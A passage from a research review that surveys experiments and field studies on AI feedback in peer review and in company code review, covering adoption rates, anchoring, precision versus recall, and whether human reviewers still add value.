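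Some reviewers may still have taken less care with their first drafts because they expected the system to catch problems. The organisers had announced it beforehand in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*. Comparing the feedback and control groups wouldn't reveal any drop in care if reviewers in both had the same expectation.

The main drawback is the extra time it takes. Reviewers get help only after they have written a full review, so it can't save them any of the initial search or writing. They then have to reopen work they thought they had finished. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*. Some who hadn't revised called the suggestions redundant or said they concerned only wording, and one blamed laziness. While 78% said they had intended to revise, only 57%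 did so. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

Those percentages probably don't apply to all ICLR reviewers, because the volunteers in the survey revised about twice as often as recipients in the main study. The survey also showed no clear sign that the comments made people feel less responsible for their reviews, which fits with the fact that they had formed their opinions before seeing the comments.

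Suggestions that arrive after a review is written are also easier to ignore than a pre-filled critique, because they have no effect unless somebody acts on them. Developers in Tufano and colleagues' study kept 81% of the issues in their pre-filled reviews, while ICLR reviewers took up about 18% of the suggestions they received. This difference in defaults can't be the only reason for the gap, because the comments were also of different kinds, but it could matter a great deal.

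Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for those developers, that a person finds 50% of the flaws and a model independently finds 42%. The model can then add 21 percentage points. If the person adopts 81% of the model's new findings, the final review covers 67% of the flaws. If they adopt 18%, it covers only 54%, so showing the model's comments last would have protected the person's own search but added very little to it. Making people accept or reject each late comment might raise the adoption rate, though it would take more of their time.

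### Later trials in peer review

Kim and colleagues studied the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where only some reviewers could use language models. The organisers randomly selected 10% of the papers whose authors permitted the use of AI and moved them to a policy that banned it. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses.

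The policies made almost no difference to the verdicts. Average scores were 3.32 under the permissive policy and 3.31 under the ban, on a six-point scale. The conference accepted 26.5% of papers under the permissive policy and 27.0% under the ban. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The area chairs, who oversee reviewers, also rated them slightly higher, but adjusting for length halved this advantage. The advantage disappeared in a second comparison, which used reviews of the same 940 papers by people whom the organisers had randomly assigned to one policy or the other.

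Many reviewers broke the rules, which would have made any real differences look smaller. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a forbidden use. Some respondents recommended forming an opinion first and then using the model only to improve the wording, but the trial didn't test this because it didn't control when reviewers consulted a model.

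ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a tool closer to the one at ICLR. Reviewers of papers on language technology can paste in their draft comments on a paper's weaknesses, and REVAS gives feedback on qualities such as specificity. It doesn't see the paper or suggest new criticisms. In a pilot in March 2026, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews. The reviews improved after editing, but only as measured by REVAS itself, and the organisers plan a wider evaluation.

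NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has designed a 2026 experiment that compares unassisted reviewing with two kinds of help from a language model, one open-ended and one more structured. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which help the reviewer had. No results appear to be available yet. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the AAAI conference that instead provided AI reviews of the papers themselves. These reviews could point out flaws that human reviewers had missed, but they could also narrow the reviewers' search if read first.

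### Comparing help before and after

*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders directly in veterinary radiology. Its 19 radiologists saw an AI system's findings either from the start or only after making a provisional decision. The paper suggests that AI findings may help most when they disrupt people's thinking least, so making people wait for them isn't necessarily an improvement.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested anchoring in a general estimation task. Participants saw a high or low number either before or after reading some background information, and then gave an estimate. The measure of anchoring was

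$$\frac{|\text{estimate} - \text{anchor}|}{|\text{true value} - \text{anchor}|}$$

A value of 0 means the estimate equals the anchor, so lower values mean stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the background. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper reports a standardised difference of 0.52, while its averages and standard deviations imply nearly 0.8. Participants also saw the late anchor before they had committed to an estimate. Writing a full review first might protect against anchoring more or less than this delay did, since finding flaws is a different task from estimating a number.

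No published experiment appears to have used summaries, programs or papers with planted flaws to compare showing people a model's critique before they write their own with showing it afterwards. Researchers could give one group the critique at the start, give a second group the same critique after they had submitted their own, and have a third group work alone. If the critique missed some planted flaws and included some false complaints, the experiment would show whether people who wrote first still reported the flaws they would have found alone, and whether they accepted enough of the model's correct advice to justify the extra time.

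## AI review comments in companies' code review

Most of the experiments so far used short texts or small programs, and several used models from 2024 or earlier. Developers at companies review changes that may span many files, and some know the code well while others have never seen it. Some of their AI tools can now search the whole project. Field studies show how developers treat AI comments in these conditions, but they give only indirect evidence on whether reviews become more thorough, because nobody knows how many flaws the changes contain.

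### Two kinds of help at WirelessCar

Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tested two versions of an AI assistant at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company where four of the five authors worked. They first interviewed seven employees, who complained of late reviews, very large changes, and too little explanation of what a change was for. The team then built both versions on o4-mini, an OpenAI model. Each could search the change, the rest of the project's code, and the ticket describing the change's purpose.

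In one version, the model wrote a summary and a list of possible problems before the reviewer started. In the other, reviewers worked as usual and the model answered only when asked. The researchers included the second version partly because the 29-developer experiment had suggested that ready-made comments narrow people's search for problems.

Ten employees, mostly software engineers, took part, and four belonged to the team that owned the code. Each reviewed two real changes of similar, moderate size, one with each version. The researchers rotated which version went with which change, watched the sessions and interviewed the participants afterwards.

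Participants generally preferred to have the review at the start, though the paper doesn't say how many did. They liked it for large changes, unfamiliar code and new team members, and one would also use it for small, low-risk changes where the AI could do most of the work. Some preferred asking for help to getting a review at the start when they knew the code well or wanted full control. One participant suggested combining the two by reading the model's summary, looking for problems alone, then asking whether there were any more. Another thought the tool would be more useful to authors before they sent a change to a colleague.

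Participants complained that the assistant wrongly reported a missing import, made other suggestions that were unclear, and wrote reviews that could be long and slow to arrive. They also struggled to tell important findings from minor ones. In the first round of interviews, one engineer had warned that people who get too many false alarms stop reading them and then miss the real problems. A participant in the experiment worried about being "a bit colored" by the model's list and missing something else. Another guessed that a team that misses ten issues today might miss two with such a tool.

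The study can't show which of them was right, because the researchers recorded opinions and didn't count the problems people found. The preferences are a little worrying, since people most wanted a ready-made review for large or unfamiliar changes, where they are least able to check it. They would probably also find the fewest problems on their own in those changes, so both the benefit of an AI review and the risk of relying on it too much may be greatest there.

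Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, report a smaller study with less favourable results. Eight experienced developers commented on AI reviews of ten Java methods, and the researchers classed six comments as positive, eight as neutral and ten as negative. Nine developers then tried the tool for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time, but only two used it regularly. The researchers call the results encouraging, but the results look mixed at best. They tested models of the Llama 2 generation, which were already old by 2025.

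### How often developers act on AI comments

Much larger studies have counted what developers do with AI comments. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (*RovoDev Code Reviewer*, 2026) describe a year of use at their employer, the software company Atlassian. Their tool, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote more than 54,000 comments across over 1,900 projects. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 public Python projects on GitHub. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared code suggestions by AI agents with those by people. OpenAI has published a figure for its Codex reviewer.

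| Study | What counted as acting on a comment | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The code changed in a later commit | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| Trębacz and colleagues (Codex) | The author changed the code | 52.7% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues (Copilot) | Someone marked the discussion resolved | 72.9% | – |
| Cynthia and colleagues (Cursor) | Someone marked the discussion resolved | 67.2% | – |
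| Cynthia and colleagues (Codex) | Someone marked the discussion resolved | 54.8% | – |
| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | The suggested code went into the project | 16.6% | 56.5% |

The rates for AI comments range from 17% to 73%, and much of that range must come from differences in what the studies measured. A developer can mark a discussion resolved with one click, but a suggestion counts as adopted only if the developer uses the code. In both studies that compared AI and human comments, developers acted on the human ones more often. The gap at Atlassian was small, perhaps because a second model there removed AI comments that seemed unlikely to lead to a change.

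Developers who reply to AI comments often reject them. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports that developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit, each of which was paired with a developer's feedback. Their reasons included false alarms, requests outside the scope of the change, and misunderstandings of what the developer intended. The rejection rate may be much lower among comments that nobody answers. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments in Cynthia and colleagues' data had any reply, and people may be more likely to reply when they disagree.

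### Why OpenAI put precision first

OpenAI put precision first for its deployed reviewer, whereas most CriticGPT results used a search setting that favoured longer critiques. Trębacz and colleagues explain that many apparent problems come from misreading what the user wanted. Even a true comment, such as one about a typo in a private research notebook, can take more attention than it is worth. Developers can write instructions telling the reviewer to report only the most critical problems, as many as possible, or something in between.

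Developers can see more real bugs with a more precise AI reviewer, even if it finds fewer, because they read more of its comments. Suppose one reviewer finds 60% of the bugs but raises so many false alarms that developers read only half its comments. They will then see about 30% of the bugs. A more selective reviewer might find only 45%, but if developers read 90% of its comments, they will see about 40%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the danger the WirelessCar engineer had in mind.

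The drawback is that a missing comment becomes harder to interpret. Codex's reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Some of the other 64% must contain bugs a reviewer that comments more often would have mentioned, and a developer can't tell which.

OpenAI's other evidence is favourable but limited. Over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but few people usually react. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) found that Google developers gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of automated comments. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also say that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, but they give no number. The models that write OpenAI's code may have improved over the same period, which would also have reduced the need for fixes.

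Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, so it may overlook its own characteristic mistakes. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on changes written by Codex, against 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues think these rates are similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on Codex's own code. But in a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. An earlier AI reviewer had flagged these bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test couldn't include bugs that both generations of the model overlook.

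### What acceptance rates leave out

An acceptance rate is at best a rough measure of precision, because people can accept a comment that is wrong or trivial, especially if doing so is easy. Cynthia and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a resolved comment was whether it included a ready-made code change. This may be partly because such comments are better, since a model can most easily write a fix for a clear problem. But it also takes less effort to accept a false complaint with a fix attached than to investigate it.

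The share of AI comments that developers mark as resolved also depends on a team's habits. The company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* had a policy on resolving comments, and its developers labelled 73.8% of the AI comments "resolved" and 21.3% "won't fix". The resolved share was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

Developers may leave a comment unresolved without rejecting it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 replies that developers had written to unresolved comments. In 114 of them, about a quarter, the developer had accepted the advice or already acted on it, and in another 25 the developer had put it off.

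Even a change to the right line may not fix the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or below but accepts −3:

1. A reviewer points this out.
2. The author reformats the line, which makes the comment look outdated although the function behaves as before.
3. The author adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero.
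4. The author moves the check into another function and corrects it.
5. A later edit to that other function lets zero through again.

A count based on changed lines would record a success at step 2, and a test of the reviewer's own example would pass from step 3, but the complaint is fully settled only at step 4. In simulated histories of small Python programs, Alenezi found that treating a complaint as settled once its line had changed wrongly counted about 73% of the problems that were still there as settled. He doesn't claim that this happens as often in real projects, but studies that count changed lines or closed discussions can't rule it out.

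Acceptance rates don't measure recall. If a change has ten bugs and an AI reviewer reports one, which the author fixes, the acceptance rate is 100% even though the reviewer missed the other nine.

This becomes a larger problem when a company trains its AI reviewer on which comments developers accept. Atlassian trained its filter on more than 50,000 earlier AI comments, each labelled by whether the code changed afterwards. Such a filter should remove a lot of vague advice. It could also learn to remove true comments that developers find inconvenient, such as a warning that the whole design is unsound, which would raise the acceptance rate.

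### Fewer comments from people

Reviewers at Atlassian wrote 35.6% fewer comments of their own with the AI tool, and the median time to complete a change fell by 30.8%. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues count both as benefits. Fewer human comments are a benefit if the AI had already raised the same points or developers fixed problems before a colleague looked, but a loss if colleagues read less carefully because the AI had already reviewed the code.

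Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo raised only 10% of human reviewers' points, which gives some reason for concern. If the overlap at Atlassian was that small, duplicated points can't explain a fall of more than a third. But Atlassian's tool used a different model and could also see the ticket behind each change, so the overlap may well have been larger.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments have also become sparser in open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI help, and to 46% for changes with no detected AI help. The share of changes with no detected AI help that received any human review stayed at about 80%.

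Larger changes could account for much of this. At Meta, the amount of code in each change by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). A reviewer who wrote as many comments per change as before would write only 49% as many per line, so a drop in comments per line needn't mean that reviewers have become lazier.

Changes written by AI agents often get little human attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of them received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of changes written by people. Estimates of how many get no human review vary widely. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% of agent-written changes in popular projects had no recorded review or only a review by another agent. *3100 Opinions* puts the share accepted without human review at 34.5%, but it averages across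 projects, so a few projects that accept thousands of unreviewed changes have less influence. Both studies could miss people who read a change without commenting.

When people do discuss agent-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found 11.8% more rounds of discussion for agent-written code than for human-written code.

Code reviews involving AI agents have sometimes been faster, but not clearly better. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million changes in 207 projects. Projects that adopted AI agents reached decisions faster when an agent started the review or several agents took part, but most combinations of people and AI showed more warning signs of poor review than people working alone. These signs include very large changes and missing explanations, but none measures missed bugs.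 One sign appears whenever a single reviewer, human or AI, handles at least half of an author's changes, so it always appears when a company has a bot review everything. Agents also tended to review larger changes. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI made reviews worse, and it doesn't support the claim that AI made them better.

### Does a human reviewer still add anything?

Some people argue that current models find so many problems that a human reviewer adds little. The best evidence for this from ordinary work comes from Meta, whose RADAR system approves some low-risk changes without human review. Developers undid these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR sends riskier changes to people, so the changes it approves should do better regardless of who reviews them. A fair test would randomly send some of the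 low-risk changes to human reviewers. Still, the figures suggest that a company can identify many changes in which a human reviewer would have found little to correct.

Recent models can also correct one another's programs. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 review each other's programs for 116 competition problems that had appeared after the models' training. The reviewing model could rewrite a program but not run it. Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed the tests from 71.6% to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5's review lowered the share for Claude's programs from 91.4% to 82.8%, repairing three and breaking thirteen.

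Someone who accepted the three repairs and rejected the thirteen mistakes would have reached 94%. A human reviewer might not be able to do this by reading the code, since OpenAI's contractors struggled to choose between programs for hard problems of this kind. Running both versions on good tests would be more reliable, if somebody had written them.

The usual reply is that people supply three things a model lacks: knowledge of what the code is meant to do, knowledge of the surrounding project, and responsibility for the result. The evidence is strongest for the first two. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 replies, and developers said in 112 of them that the code was deliberate and in 67 that the AI's comment was wrong. In one case the AI flagged an alert for staying on the screen too long, and the developer replied that this was intended. Even a very capable model can't deduce this intention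 from the code if nobody has written it down.

People also comment on a wider range of topics than AI does. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, over 95% of AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and shared knowledge. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* reports that human reviewers in open-source projects gave more feedback on design, though Atlassian is describing its own product.

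However, the replies in Cynthia and colleagues' sample came from the developers who wrote the changes, not from independent reviewers. They show that the AI's comments should be judged by someone who knows the purpose of the code, who can often be the developer. The case for a second person depends on what that person would notice that the developer and the AI both miss. None of these field studies measured this, but a company could do so by having people review a random sample of changes that its AI reviewer had passed, without seeing the AI's verdict, and then checking the problems they reported.

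The argument from responsibility is based more on principle than on data. At Atlassian, human reviewers still make the final decision, so everyone knows whom to ask when something breaks, but this doesn't show that the person who approved a change had read it carefully.

### What reviewers of AI-written changes ask for

When an AI agent has written a change, the reviewer can't rely on a colleague to explain it. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) ran design workshops with 17 practitioners who had reviewed such changes across several files. Participants wrote down 64 difficulties, grouped them, and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust problems received 12 of the 17 votes. Agents didn't explain why they had chosen a solution or what they had assumed, and they presented unreliable code as confidently as sound code, so reviewers felt they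 had to read every line with equal care.

Seven of the participants returned to sketch a tool that would help. They wanted to start with an overview of the change and the reasoning behind it, then see which files and lines carried the most risk, and finally read the code in small pieces, each linked to the part of the request it was meant to fulfil. They also proposed a "judge", a second AI that would mark possible problems with red, yellow and green lights. The researchers warn that its verdicts would be as hard to trust as the code, so a tool should present them only as hints about where to look.

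The team then showed an animated prototype to 43 practitioners, after discarding 54 other survey responses that appeared to be AI-generated. Reading the code in small pieces scored highest, at 3.91 out of 5, and the overview scored lowest, at 3.50. Sixty-three percent of respondents expected reviews to take less effort than with their current tools. They had only watched a demonstration, so their answers show what appealed to them, not whether they would find more bugs.

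Some of these features could themselves narrow a reviewer's search. In the sketches, the tool rates a line as riskier if people have rarely changed it. A line that people edit every week would get a low rating even if it contained a new bug, and a reviewer short of time might never read it.
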